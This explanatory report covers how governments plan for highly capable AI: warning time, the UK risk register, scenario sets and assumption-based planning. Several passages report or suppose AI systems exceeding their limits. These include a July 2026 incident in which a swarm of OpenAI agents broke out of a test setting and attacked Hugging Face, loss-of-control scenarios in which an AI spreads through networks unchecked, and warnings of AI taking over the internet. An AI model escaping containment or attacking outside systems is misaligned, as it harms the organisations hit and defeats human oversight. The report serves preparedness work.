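# How governments plan for highly capable AI that may leave them little time to respond

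## The planning problem: acting on a capability that may not arrive

Governments increasingly plan for AI systems more capable than any that exist. Frontier AI is the usual name for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models can write software, answer technical questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. In 2023 the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* defined frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, so the definition included systems nobody had built yet.

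Two other terms describe what might come later. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though people disagree about where to draw the line. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Its meaning has become less fixed in Washington, where by December 2026 federal agencies were applying "super intelligence" to frontier models that US companies had already built, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* shows.

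Governments routinely plan for things that may never happen. Health ministries buy antiviral drugs for an influenza strain that does not yet exist. During the Cold War, governments built shelters and staffed command bunkers for a nuclear attack that never came. In both cases, the possible loss was very large, and the protection would take too long to put in place once the emergency began.

Uncertainty alone is a weak reason to wait. Suppose a measure costs £10 million and would prevent £5 billion of damage if a certain capability appeared. On average, the measure pays for itself if the probability of that capability appearing is above 0.2 per cent. The planner only needs to know whether the probability is above that figure.

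Weighing precautions against the losses they might prevent can justify almost any precaution if the imagined loss is large enough. Preparation can also do harm. The UK government worried in 2023 that disproportionate public anxiety could keep people from adopting useful AI. Jim Mitre, who directs work on global risks at RAND, an American policy research institute, says that a crash national programme to build AGI first might spur China to race, and that a moratorium on development might let a rival pull ahead. Planners therefore look first for no-regrets measures, which are worth taking whether or not the feared capability arrives.

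### Warning time and response time

Warning time is the interval between the moment a government could know of a capability or threat and the moment harm could follow. The clock starts when the knowledge is there to be had, even if no official has it yet. Response time is what a government needs to detect the problem, decide what to do and carry out a measure that works. A plan passes the basic test only if

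detecting + deciding + acting < warning time.

In an invented case, a company finds in January that its new model can do something dangerous, and criminals will have the same ability the following January, so the warning time is twelve months. Word takes three months to reach the right ministry, ministers take four to choose a measure, and the measure takes eight to carry out. That adds up to fifteen months, so the response comes three months too late. If ministers decide in one month instead of four, the total falls to twelve, which still leaves no margin. If officials have instead done half of the eight months' work beforehand, the total falls to eleven, and the response is ready in time even though ministers still take four months to decide. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* likewise concludes, in general terms, that people have to develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before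 it begins.

In practice nobody knows the figures this well. Experts disagree about how fast AI will advance and which model of progress to trust, a condition planners call deep uncertainty. A plan that works if the warning time matches the average estimate may fail badly if the time is short, so the low end of the range matters more than the middle.

When the time to respond begins is also uncertain. Developers use new models inside the company before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, which is known as internal deployment. During that period a dangerous capability can exist without the government knowing, and the UK government judged in 2023 that governments would "highly likely" lack full insight into private progress. Whether a government "could know" therefore depends partly on what companies must tell it or choose to tell it.

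Some developments may come with almost no warning. According to *Burnham* (Self, 2026), the AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing frontier models, told the Prime Minister in November 2026 that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration in AI progress might appear only once the acceleration was under way. If that is right, a government that waits for such evidence will have no warning time left when it begins to decide what to do.

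### Two ways AI may compress time

AI may shorten the interval between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. If a locksmith discovers how to open a common front-door lock in seconds, householders have years to change their locks when the trick takes years to learn, but only a few weeks when someone turns it into a phone app. Open-weight models strongly affect this interval for AI, because anyone can download their trained parameters and no one can withdraw the copies. Defenders have some time to prepare while open models lag behind the best commercial ones, as the UK government observed they mostly did in 2023.

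US agencies now plan for the end of such a period. In a joint statement on 2 December 2026, they said they expected the newest models' abilities in cryptography to come into widespread use, including by criminals and hostile states, and that they aimed to harden the country's systems before then.

Time can also run short during an incident, which may unfold faster than officials can convene. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, suffered a cyberattack in late November 2026 that forced some services offline. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records the Prime Minister's view that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools, although investigators had not finished their work. It also describes a bill that would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an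 attack is over in three hours, such a report could help the next victim but not the first.

A government can be ready for fast spread but unprepared for a fast incident, or the reverse. To prepare for fast spread, it has to start protective work earlier. For a fast incident, it has to decide in advance who has the authority to act, for example by naming the official who may disconnect a network at night without calling a meeting.

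### Four ways of looking ahead

Officials use four methods to look ahead, and people often confuse them. The encryption that protects bank transfers and medical records can illustrate each one.

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of developments that could matter to policy but have not yet been noticed. A scanner might pick out an unusual mathematics paper on a method that encryption depends on. Forecasting estimates how likely a development is by a certain date, such as a 10 per cent chance that someone breaks a given encryption standard by 2030. Foresight is the wider practice of exploring several possible futures to test whether present decisions would still make sense in them. A foresight team would suppose that someone broke the standard in 2028 and ask whether hospitals could still exchange records.

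Intelligence warning addresses the most urgent question, which is whether harm is on its way and someone must act now. For example, analysts would look for signs that a hostile state was already reading protected messages. This tradition fits some AI risks poorly because warning analysts are used to watching for intent. The UK government's 2023 paper uses the word "threat" only for a malicious risk that involves an actor with intent. With loss of control, where an AI system acts outside anyone's ability to direct or stop it, there may be no hostile government or criminal group to watch.

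A careful forecast can also be too short-term to help a planner. The 2023 paper judged full automation of computer hacking unlikely by 2025, using a published scale on which "unlikely" means a 25 to 35 per cent chance. The forecast covered only about 18 months, so it was of little use to a department that needs five years to replace its computer systems.

### Which capability would break which plan?

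"Is AGI coming?" is a poor question for a planner. People who agree on every fact about a system may still disagree on whether it counts as AGI. Even if a health ministry or central bank knew that AGI was coming, it would not know what to change. And a system with one dangerous skill can cause harm even if it falls well short of people at everything else. In their 2025 work on AGI and national security, RAND's researchers did not guess whether AGI would come in years, in decades or never. They argued that the consequences would be grave enough to justify steps now.

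A more useful exercise starts with existing plans, each of which depends on a belief about what adversaries or machines cannot do. Officials can write down that belief, name the capability that would make it false, and estimate how long it would take to replace the plan. In 2023, for instance, the UK government judged that terrorists' dependence on physical supply chains would almost certainly remain an obstacle to sophisticated AI-assisted attacks. A counter-terrorism plan based on that judgement would need revision if AI made materials much easier to obtain, whether or not anyone called the system AGI.

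Encryption is a current example. Governments had scheduled a slow move to "post-quantum" methods because a future quantum computer could defeat much of the encryption now in use. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that an executive order earlier in 2026 brought the US federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030. The old schedule was based on the assumption that nothing would crack the underlying mathematics before a large quantum computer did. AI gave reason to doubt this. On 2 December, officials announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use, though the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA), which sets security rules for the most sensitive US networks, told the operators of those networks to speed up the move.

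If, as an illustration, criminals could exploit such a weakness by the end of 2028, the US federal schedule would finish a year or two late. Sources differ on Britain's date. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives 2035 as the completion date for large organisations, while WPXI's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses* gives the start of 2031 as a goal shared with the United States. Britain would be at least six years late on the first date and about two years late on the second. The position is worse for some data, because the NSA believes that adversaries already collect encrypted material to read later. If someone has already copied a diplomatic cable that must stay secret for ten years, migrating afterwards would not protect it.

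The replacement could fail as well. A few days before the NSA's advisory, the AI company Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematical case for two of the new standards. Anthropic said the method does not break either standard in practice, but that its own long-run confidence in them had fallen somewhat. This is why security officials now emphasize "crypto-agility", the ability to find and swap an encryption method without rebuilding the system around it. It is close to a pure no-regrets measure because it helps whether the threat comes from a quantum computer, a discovery by AI or a discovery by people.

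Reviewing plans one at a time misses two problems. A single general system might break many plans in the same month, when the same few specialists would have to repair them all. The review also misses risks for which no plan exists, which is roughly the case for loss of control. For these two problems, the broad question about very capable AI is still somewhat useful because it prompts planners to imagine failures that no department is responsible for.

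### Official interest, 2023 to 2026

The 2023 British paper already described this difficulty. It forecast faster threats and lower barriers for unskilled attackers, and described "significant potential for technological surprise". Two years later, RAND made the argument to national security officials in Washington. Mitre advised that, at a minimum, the government should avoid being surprised, and he suggested that military cyber operators work directly with the newest models to learn what the models can do.

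Heads of government discussed the subject in the autumn of 2026 and disagreed about it. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Two days later President Trump answered that the only control AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*). He called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy".

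The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, took nearly the opposite view before a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He said the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", by which he meant recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems without human direction. He asked other countries to agree that humans must always keep control. He also set out four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and protection against misuse. He wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027.

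Amodei's 6 to 12 months, counted from September 2026, end between March and September 2027, so the summit would come two to eight months after the danger he described. Amodei expressed a worry, not a forecast, and he runs a company with interests of its own. Still, a signed compact would have to be turned into measures that work, and Burnham himself conceded that the world could not wait for the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Trump's position, taken as a claim about time, relies entirely on a quick decision at the top. That could shorten the decision stage of a response, but not detection or the years it takes to replace equipment.

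The US government has been more active than the President's words suggest. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). On 3 December, six companies accepted deadlines under an accord with the White House, including one to hire an external auditor of model safety by the end of 2026 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). But the US counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of only about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the British body receives, according to the Associated Press (2026).

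### What frontier systems can do now

The newest public evidence concerns code-breaking and hacking. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's earlier papers on them. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but they brought forward their own post-quantum migration, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. They have withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot judge how much the models did alone or how close the weaknesses are to a usable attack. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of its test setting and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Burnham told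 Parliament that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, though that count depends on how well investigators can recognise AI's part in an attack. AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, and the AI Security Institute sees evidence that this is speeding up development. Burnham said the world "could be approaching" development with little or no human involvement.

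## Entering future AI in a national risk assessment

Many governments keep a list of the worst emergencies they might face. Dangers on the list are more likely to have a plan and a responsible department. Britain keeps a classified version, the National Security Risk Assessment, and a public one, the National Risk Register. The latest edition of the register, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July.

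Planners outside central government rely on the classified assessment too. England's 38 local resilience forums, which bring together the emergency services and other local responders, use it when they plan. The Welsh Government adapts the assessment's risks for its own classified register. If officials in London leave a risk out, local planners may miss it as well.

### How Britain scores a risk

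Officials begin by asking experts inside and outside government what could go wrong. Each risk then goes to a "lead government department", usually the one that already deals with the subject day to day. According to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), that department must assess the risk and make sure arrangements exist for planning, response and recovery.

The department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely versions. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Officials use the scenario to decide how much to prepare, not as a prediction.

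The department next estimates likelihood, the chance that the scenario happens at least once within a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for malicious risks such as terrorism and cyberattacks, which change faster. The department can use records and models to estimate the likelihood of a flood. For an attack, it assesses what hostile people intend, what they are capable of and how vulnerable their targets are, then combines the three judgements into one percentage.

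The department rates the scenario from 0 to 5 on seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, essential services, the economy and security, and combines the ratings into one impact score. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) gives the scales, some of which appear below. The department scores likelihood separately, so a risk can have a 2 for likelihood and a 5 for impact.

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
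|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | above 25% | more than 1,000 | tens of billions |

Independently chaired panels of technical and scientific experts then challenge the department's work. Officials also attach a confidence rating and show the uncertainty as lines around each score.

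The government prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power, rather than writing a separate plan for every cause. An internal exercise, the National Capabilities Assessment, compares 23 response capabilities with planners' worst-case scenarios. In 2026 the government for the first time assigned a dedicated team to challenge the assessment's findings.

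### Why future AI fits the method badly

A hydrologist can look up how often a river has flooded, but no comparable record exists for a kind of AI system that has not yet been built, so the likelihood depends on opinions, which differ widely. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a scenario at 0.5 per cent and another puts it at 20 per cent. These estimates would score 2 and 4. Their average is about 10 per cent, which also scores 4, and anyone who saw only the average would not know that the estimates differed by a factor of forty.

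The register already contains risks that share this difficulty. One is a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, for which there are no recorded cases to count. Another is a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, or "disease X". A new 2026 entry on a widespread digital outage has a likelihood anywhere from 1 per cent to more than 25 per cent, and an impact from moderate to catastrophic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The government could publish an equally wide range for AI. In most of the register's likelihood bands, the top figure is also about five times the bottom one, so an assessor needs only a rough estimate.

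The assessment looks only two years ahead for malicious risks, which can be too short for planning. Suppose a dangerous use of AI has a 3 per cent chance of happening in the next two years and a 40 per cent chance in the next five. It would score 3 for likelihood as a malicious risk, but 5 if the assessment covered five years. A department that needs four years to replace vulnerable equipment should use the five-year score, but under the rules for malicious risks it would get the two-year score.

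It may also be unclear whether the rules for attacks or for accidents apply, and the choice can change a risk's score even when everyone agrees on the danger. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the incident looked like a cyberattack to the victim and like an accident to the developer. Suppose a more serious incident of this kind had a steady 2 per cent chance of happening each year. It would score 3 if assessed as an attack, because its chance over two years is about 4 per cent, but 4 if assessed as an accident, because its chance over five years is nearly 10 per cent.

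It is also hard to decide which department should be responsible for AI risk. The British system gives a risk to the department that knows the subject best, which works well for floods or animal disease. But a general-purpose model might help one person attack a hospital's computers, another design a pathogen and a third commit fraud. Different officials handle these problems, and the people who understand the model may have no authority over hospitals, laboratories or banks.

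### Four ways to include AI

Giving AI its own acute entry puts the most pressure on government to prepare. An acute risk is an event that needs an emergency response, so the entry would require an owner and a worst-case scenario against which officials could check their preparations. The disadvantage is that somebody has to choose one or a few scenarios from a very large number. Readers may mistake the chosen scenarios for forecasts, and planners may keep preparing for them after the technology has changed.

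A chronic risk is a long-term challenge that gradually wears away security, the economy or people's way of life. This category suits the slow effects of AI, such as lost jobs or declining trust in what people see online. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* argues that traditional probability-based assessments work less well for such risks because they are systemic and enduring. It instead explores possible futures and maps how one risk affects another. But the government mostly deals with chronic risks through changes in policy, which would be too slow during a sudden attack.

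Officials can also treat AI as something that makes other risks worse. This is probably the easiest approach to apply, because people already work on cyberattacks, biological attacks and fraud. Those responsible for each risk would ask whether AI has made attackers more capable and, if it has, raise their estimate of the risk's likelihood or impact. FAS and FLI's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing book for American policymakers, similarly describes much of the danger as a worsening of existing cyber, information and weapons risks.

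However, the British scoring scale can hide such a change. If AI tripled the likelihood of an attack from 7 to 21 per cent, the score would still be 4. A risk above 25 per cent already has the highest score, so a further increase would not change it.

Listing risks separately can also hide the chance that several happen together. The 2026 register has new entries for cyberattacks on data centres, water systems and police systems, each with a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent. If each attack had a 10 per cent chance and the three were unrelated, the chance of all three happening in the period would be 0.1 per cent, which falls in the lowest band. If a single AI model made all three easier, the chance might be 2 or 3 per cent, two bands higher. Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that the government encourages policy makers to identify linked and compound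 risks at every update (Parallel Parliament, *National Security*, 2026).

The last option is a specialist register, maintained by people who understand the technology, with more scenarios and technical detail than a national list has room for. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which is responsible for protecting England from health threats, already has one. Its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) covers the next five years and complements the national register. Each scenario comes with a detailed response and mitigation plan, according to Clinical Services Journal's *UKHSA publishes first Health Security Risk Assessment in boost to pandemic preparedness*. The weakness of a specialist register is that it is separate from the main system, so a local emergency planner or a minister comparing floods with power cuts may never open it.

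A government can use all four at once. An acute entry is the hardest to write and the easiest to put off, but it leads most directly to a test of whether the country could cope.

### What Britain chose

Tech Monitor reported in 2023 that AI had appeared in the National Risk Register for the first time, and critics accused ministers of not knowing how to respond to it. None of the 89 risks in the 2025 edition was about AI itself. The government mentioned AI in a passage on chronic risks, saying it might increase misinformation or, "if handled improperly", reduce economic competitiveness.

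The Chronic Risks Analysis followed in July 2025, with AI as one of 26 risks. Its AI entry focuses on frontier models and is much more specific about security. Officials warned that such models might help people design biological weapons, carry out more sophisticated cyberattacks or commit fraud on a larger scale. They also thought easier access to AI, especially open-source models, could strengthen less skilled attackers. They discussed jobs and an international AI arms race under longer-term uncertainties, but not loss of control.

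The analysis may also become outdated quickly. The government called it a snapshot and promised a new one before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029. In the same document, officials wrote that the computing power used to train AI models was doubling every three to four months. If that rate held for a year, the newest models would be trained with eight to sixteen times as much computing power as those the officials had in mind.

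In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis did not say that it would. He replied that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which covered "the full spectrum of AI risks" and included loss of control, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He gave no likelihood or impact score for loss of control and did not say which department would lead the response.

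The July 2026 register grew to 95 risks, counting linked scenarios separately. The government said seven risks were new (Defence Online, 2026). They include interference in democracy, disruption of the criminal justice system and several digital failures and attacks. None of the additions the government described is about AI.

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) classes the "evolving impact" of AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs. It also treats AI as something that worsens other risks, such as cyberattacks, which AI can automate, speed up and make possible for less skilled attackers. At every update, the owner of each acute risk has to provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, show up in that risk and make it worse.

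That duty could be valuable, because it makes the people responsible for water or hospitals think about AI even if they have no special interest in it. But outsiders cannot easily tell how well they do this, since the underlying assessment is classified. The duty also applies only to risks that already have an entry, so nobody has to explain how AI worsens a danger that is missing from the list, as loss of control appears to be.

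The new entries also suggest that the government usually adds a risk after a related event has occurred. It added "digital resilience failure" after learning from the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, and a cyberattack on water systems after reports of attacks on the sector. The outage entry appeared in the public register two years after the outage, although officials may have updated the classified version sooner. Learning from events is sensible, but it cannot give warning of a capability that has never caused harm.

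### The American approach: sector by sector

In the United States, by contrast, federal agencies have assessed AI separately for each critical infrastructure sector. The work began under a 2023 executive order. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an audit by Congress's spending watchdog, covered 17 of these assessments, which nine agencies had produced for 16 sectors and one subsector.

Dividing the work this way largely settles who is responsible for it, since the agency in charge of a sector examines how AI might fail there or help someone attack it. The quality of the assessments depends heavily on the instructions the agencies receive. The auditors looked for basics such as a documented method, a list of potential risks, a judgement of how serious each was and a strategy for reducing it. They urged the Department of Homeland Security to update its guidance and template immediately,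 according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges DHS to Update AI Risk Assessment Guidance, Template*.

Even if each sector's assessment is good, all seventeen teams could be counting on the same few outside specialists to help their sector recover from an attack. Somebody has to add up the demands on them, and a single national assessment makes that easier.

### A draft entry

Suppose British officials wanted to add "a widely available model that can carry out a complete network attack" to the national risk assessment. They would first have to rewrite it as an event that somebody would have to respond to, because a model's existence is not an emergency. The draft entry below and its numbers are invented.

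| Part of the entry | Draft |
|---|---|
| Title | Simultaneous network attacks using a freely available AI model |
| Owner | The Cabinet Office. The science department keeps the judgement of what AI models can do up to date. |
| Scenario | A developer releases an open-weight model that can break into an organisation's network, spread through it and disable it without skilled help. Within a few days criminals disable 40 organisations, including two water companies, a hospital group and a police force. |
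| Likelihood | About 7% over two years (score 4), with a range of 2% to 32% (scores 3 to 5). Low confidence. |
| Impact | Provisionally 4: up to 200 deaths and a cost of about £3 billion. |
| Capabilities to plan for | Extra teams to restore networks; water and hospital services that can run by hand; backups that attackers cannot reach; emergency drinking water; a way to reach the public and responders if networks fail; an official with authority to disconnect systems. |

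The Cabinet Office may be better placed than the science department to own this risk. The emergency would involve water, health and policing at once, and the Cabinet Office already has a strengthened role in leading the response to crises that affect the whole system. If the science department led, it might have the least control over the response, despite knowing the most about the cause.

The likelihood is easier to discuss in three parts. Officials might put the chance that such a model becomes freely available within two years at 50 per cent, the chance that criminals would then attempt a campaign on this scale at 70 per cent, and the chance that defences against that campaign would fail as badly as the scenario requires at 20 per cent. Multiplying the three gives 7 per cent. Less worried experts might choose 20, 50 and 20 per cent, which gives 2 per cent, while more worried experts might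 choose 90, 90 and 40 per cent, which gives about 32 per cent.

The final range is wide, but the three parts show where the experts disagree. People who test AI models can help if the disagreement is mostly about when the model will become available. If it is about whether defences would hold, the government can learn more by testing a water company's network. The government also has the most influence over the last number. Cutting it from 20 to 10 per cent would halve the overall risk, however the technology developed.

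For impact, an average loss of £75 million across 40 organisations comes to £3 billion, which scores 4 for economic cost. The register's separate entries for attacks on water, data centres and policing each have an overall impact of "moderate", or 3. The difference comes from so many organisations being hit at once. Suppose the country has ten specialist teams and each needs two weeks to restore one organisation. The last ten victims would wait six weeks for a team. With twenty teams, the longest wait would be two weeks. A planner can take that comparison to a finance ministry and ask what the extra ten teams would cost.

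Several measures in the last row are close to no-regrets, because they would also help after an ordinary cyberattack or a flood. The extra teams are harder to justify on those grounds, because they matter mostly when many organisations need help at once.

### How entries fail

An entry in the risk assessment can go for years without a real owner because it looks finished. It may name a department where nobody has the staff or legal power to deal with the risk. The gap becomes clear if someone asks who would take charge on the first morning of an emergency, and the science department names the cyber experts, who then name the department responsible for the hospitals or water companies under attack.

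Other entries have an owner but no plan, because a department can describe a danger well and score it carefully without changing anything else. A reviewer can check for this by picking a capability from the entry and asking which contract, trained staff or budget line supports it. In the draft above, "extra teams to restore networks" means little until somebody has agreed to supply them. The National Capabilities Assessment is supposed to find such gaps, but it measures preparations against worst-case scenarios, so assessors have nothing to measure against when a risk has no scenario. Preparations for consequences it shares with other risks may still cover part of it.

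In the most expensive British example, pandemics had an owner, a high score and a plan, but the country was still badly prepared because the scenario was too narrow. Before 2023, the register's worst case for a pandemic was an influenza-like illness. Planners expected any new disease that spread through the air between people to behave somewhat like influenza, so that a plan for one would mostly work for the other. Covid-19 did spread that way, but the government ended up relying on mass testing, contact tracing and lockdowns, for which its influenza planning had made little provision.

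Officials have since widened their approach to cover all five routes by which diseases spread. The 2026 scenario assumes that an unknown pathogen makes up to half the population ill. The government is also reviewing the whole assessment's method, partly so that it can consider several scenarios for one risk. It plans to start applying the lessons in 2027.

An AI entry could repeat the influenza mistake. In the draft above, criminals disable networks, so planners would prepare to restore those networks. An attacker might instead quietly alter hospital records for months, and the urgent task would then be to work out which records doctors could still trust. Or, in a loss-of-control incident, an AI system might spread through networks with no criminal behind it. Restoring each victim's systems would still matter, but the most useful step might be to shut down computers in the developer's data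 centre, possibly in another country, and a plan written only for criminal attacks might not include how to contact the developer.

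## Writing scenarios and planning assumptions without a settled forecast

To write a plan, officials have to describe the future in some way, even when experts disagree about it. They often use a planning assumption, a statement they treat as true for the purpose of the plan, whatever its probability. For example, a health ministry might assume that from January 2029 criminals will have an AI model that can break into hospital computers without skilled help. The official who writes this may think it has a one-in-five chance of coming true, but includes it because engineers need a capability and a date to design against.

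The reasonable worst-case scenarios in a national risk assessment serve the same purpose. But after a few years of budgets and contracts, people can forget that the date was an assumption. "Suppose this happens in 2029" can turn into "this will happen in 2029", and nobody prepares for it to happen in 2027 or not at all. Planners can guard against this by writing several scenarios instead of one, or by questioning the assumptions in a plan they already have.

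### Scenario sets and their drivers

Most published AI scenarios start from a few drivers, which are very important factors that nobody can predict with confidence. The writers give each driver two or more possible outcomes, combine outcomes across drivers, and turn the most useful combinations into short accounts of the world in a given year.

Britain's current set of scenarios is the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which updates a set from 2023. Officials and more than 70 experts built the original set from five drivers, each with two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Analysts threw out combinations whose outcomes didn't make sense together and kept 13. The experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

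The 2026 edition has six drivers: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces and how far countries cooperate. It again has five scenarios. In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", progress slows and by 2030 AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", progress continues and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and developers neglect safety as they race one another.

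The Open Frontier scenario deserves particular attention from planners because many of the harms are still hard to contain with security measures, even though AI progress slows. A government that planned only for very capable AI could be unprepared for ordinary AI that is cheap and widespread.

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a set of scenarios with a narrower purpose. They came out of a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, run by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part. The organisers used three drivers, which give 30 possible combinations: five paths for AI capability, from a stall to exponential growth; whether or not people can reliably control the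 systems; and whether there are many leading developers, a few or just one.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota kept five of the 30 scenarios. In the first, AI progress stalls, and in the second, it stops just short of AGI. The other three involve superintelligence: several controllable systems, one controllable system, and one or more systems that nobody can control. They thought people were highly unlikely to be able to control a superintelligence, at least if it arrived soon, but they included the controllable versions because some companies and policymakers are aiming for them.

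Three of CIGI's five scenarios feature superintelligence by 2030, while only one of the five British scenarios has AI beating experts at nearly everything. These shares, 60 and 20 per cent, are not estimates of probability. The British team left likelihood out of its work, and CIGI deliberately favoured extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them.

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has published a simpler set of scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four, in which AI progress ranges from stalled to accelerated. This work contributed to the safety assessment in the International AI Safety Report 2026, according to a notice published with the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*.

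| Scenario set | What varies | Scenarios | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Capability, access, security, adoption, jobs, global cooperation | Five, from slower progress to take-off | 2030 |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota (CIGI) | Capability, control, number of leading developers | Five, from a stall to uncontrollable superintelligence | 2030 |
| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | Pace of AI progress | Four, from stalled to accelerated | 2030 |

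All three sets of scenarios stop in 2030, about four years away. If a health ministry needs six years to replace its hospital computers, none of them will cover about the last two years of the work. The sets also go out of date quickly. The first British one took from 2023 until April 2025 to reach the public, and the government replaced it 14 months later.

Officials can test a policy against a set of scenarios by asking of each one, in the Government Office for Science's words, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?" Suppose the health ministry tries this on its six-year replacement programme. The schedule looks fine in Slow Burn. In Open Frontier, attackers get good hacking tools free, and the oldest machines are in danger by the second year. In Transformation Economy, much of the profit from AI goes abroad, so the ministry might lose part of its budget halfway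 through. Disconnecting the oldest machines from the wider network in the first year would help in several of these futures, but the original plan left that until the fifth.

The British scenarios leave out any response by the UK government so that officials can test different responses against them. Readers who don't know this may mistake the scenarios for gloomy forecasts. A more common mistake is for officials to pick the middle scenario, treat it as the forecast and ignore the others. An outsider can check for this by comparing drafts of the plan from before and after the scenario exercise. If nothing changed, officials probably didn't use the scenarios in their planning.

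### Starting from the plan instead of the future

Assumption-based planning is a method for finding the beliefs on which an existing plan depends. RAND developed it for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when the army lost the enemy its long-range plans were built around. In the founding text, *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) argued that planners who extrapolated from current trends would be seriously wrong in uncertain times, and that it was better to start from what the organisation was already assuming, which could be known.

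The method has five steps. Planners first list the assumptions that would force a significant change of plan if they turned out false. Dewar, in a later book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls these "load-bearing". Planners then work out which could fail within the plan's timeframe. For each one that could, they choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show the assumption weakening. They also choose shaping actions to keep it from failing and hedging actions to prepare in case it fails anyway.

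The hospital programme might rest on the assumption that few criminals have the skill to break into the old machines. A signpost would be a freely available AI model breaking into a copy of the hospital system during a test. As a shaping action, the ministry could persuade AI developers to restrict their most capable hacking tools to vetted users. As a hedging action, it could train staff so that wards can run on paper for a week.

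The most damaging assumptions are usually those nobody wrote down. Dewar describes a manufacturing company whose plans seemed to depend on the economy continuing to boom. When his team mentioned this in late 2000, the head of planning was taken aback. The market turned before the company had fully thought through the effects of a downturn, but it was not entirely surprised. A ministry planning for AI might similarly have assumed, without saying so, that it could hire security specialists during a national emergency.

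Signposts are easier to find for technology than for politics. In an exercise for the US Army, planners imagined one world in which other countries had learned to defeat America's long-range weapons, and another in which the United Nations had become the world's policeman. For the first, they could watch for demonstrations and deployments, and they knew roughly how long the interval between the two would be. For the second, they found no single event that would settle whether the change had happened. Signposts for AI may be easy to find, because anyone can test a model, but they may give little warning. The interval was long for weapons, while an open-weight model may be demonstrated and released on the same day.

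Dewar and colleagues also give a rule for deciding what to do now and what can wait. An action can wait if a warning that the assumption is failing would come early enough for the action to take effect, or if there will be no warning but the action is quick enough to help after the assumption has failed. Any other action is a candidate for starting now. Training ward staff to use paper takes a few weeks, so the ministry might reasonably wait for the signpost. Replacing ten thousand machines takes years, and no plausible signpost would come early enough.

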